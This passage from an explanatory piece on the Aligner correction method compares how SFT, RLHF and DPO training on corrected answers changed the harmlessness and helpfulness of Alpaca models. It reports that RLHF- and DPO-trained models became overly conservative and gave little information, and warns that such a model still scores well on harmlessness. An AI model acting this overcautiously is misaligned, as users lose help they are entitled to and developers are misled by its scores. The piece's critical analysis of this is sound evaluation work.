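| Alpaca-7B, DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B, SFT | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B, RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B, DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B, SFT | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Harmlessness improved greatly in every case, but helpfulness improved reliably only with SFT. Ji and colleagues observe that models trained with RLHF and DPO became too conservative and gave less information. They suspect that RLHF loses information by going through a reward model. That explanation doesn't fit DPO, which has no separate reward model and did worse on helpfulness. A more likely cause is that both methods learn from the difference between the original answer and its correction. On dangerous requests, the correction is mainly more cautious, and a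 model can exaggerate that difference until it says very little. SFT instead gives the model a complete answer to imitate.

Attaching the corrector to Alpaca-7B worked better than training the model on the corrector's output. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections kept all of the attached corrector's 58.9-point gain in harmlessness but less than half of its 36.6-point gain in helpfulness. The fine-tuned model has to write a good answer in one pass, whereas the attached corrector revises a draft.

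The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues present the method as correcting a strong model's own answers, but they state in their note on the data that Alpaca-7B wrote the original answers. If that applies to every row, the largest model learned from corrected versions of a much weaker model's answers, which may help explain why its helpfulness rose so little.

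Training also passes on the corrector's faults. In SFT, the model trains on the request and the corrected answer but not the draft. The correction for the angry parent, for example, would teach the model to argue against suggestions that nobody has made. Before training, a developer should remove corrections that make sense only next to the draft.

Ji and colleagues also ran three rounds of RLHF and DPO on Alpaca2-7B. Preference data can become outdated during such training, because the reward model learned from answers that the improving model no longer writes. In each round, they had an Aligner correct the model's current answers and used the resulting pairs as new preference data. Safety and helpfulness both improved, with helpfulness rising in every round, while the usual procedure improved only helpfulness and left the answers unsafe. Preference training therefore doesn't always cause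 the losses in the table, but outdated answers alone don't explain them, because Alpaca-7B lost 38.9 points with RLHF even though it was trained on corrections of its own answers.

Each of these training runs changes the upstream model's weights, so earlier test results don't carry over. The developer needs to test the new model without the corrector, on ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones, because a model that has learned to say very little would still score well on harmlessness.
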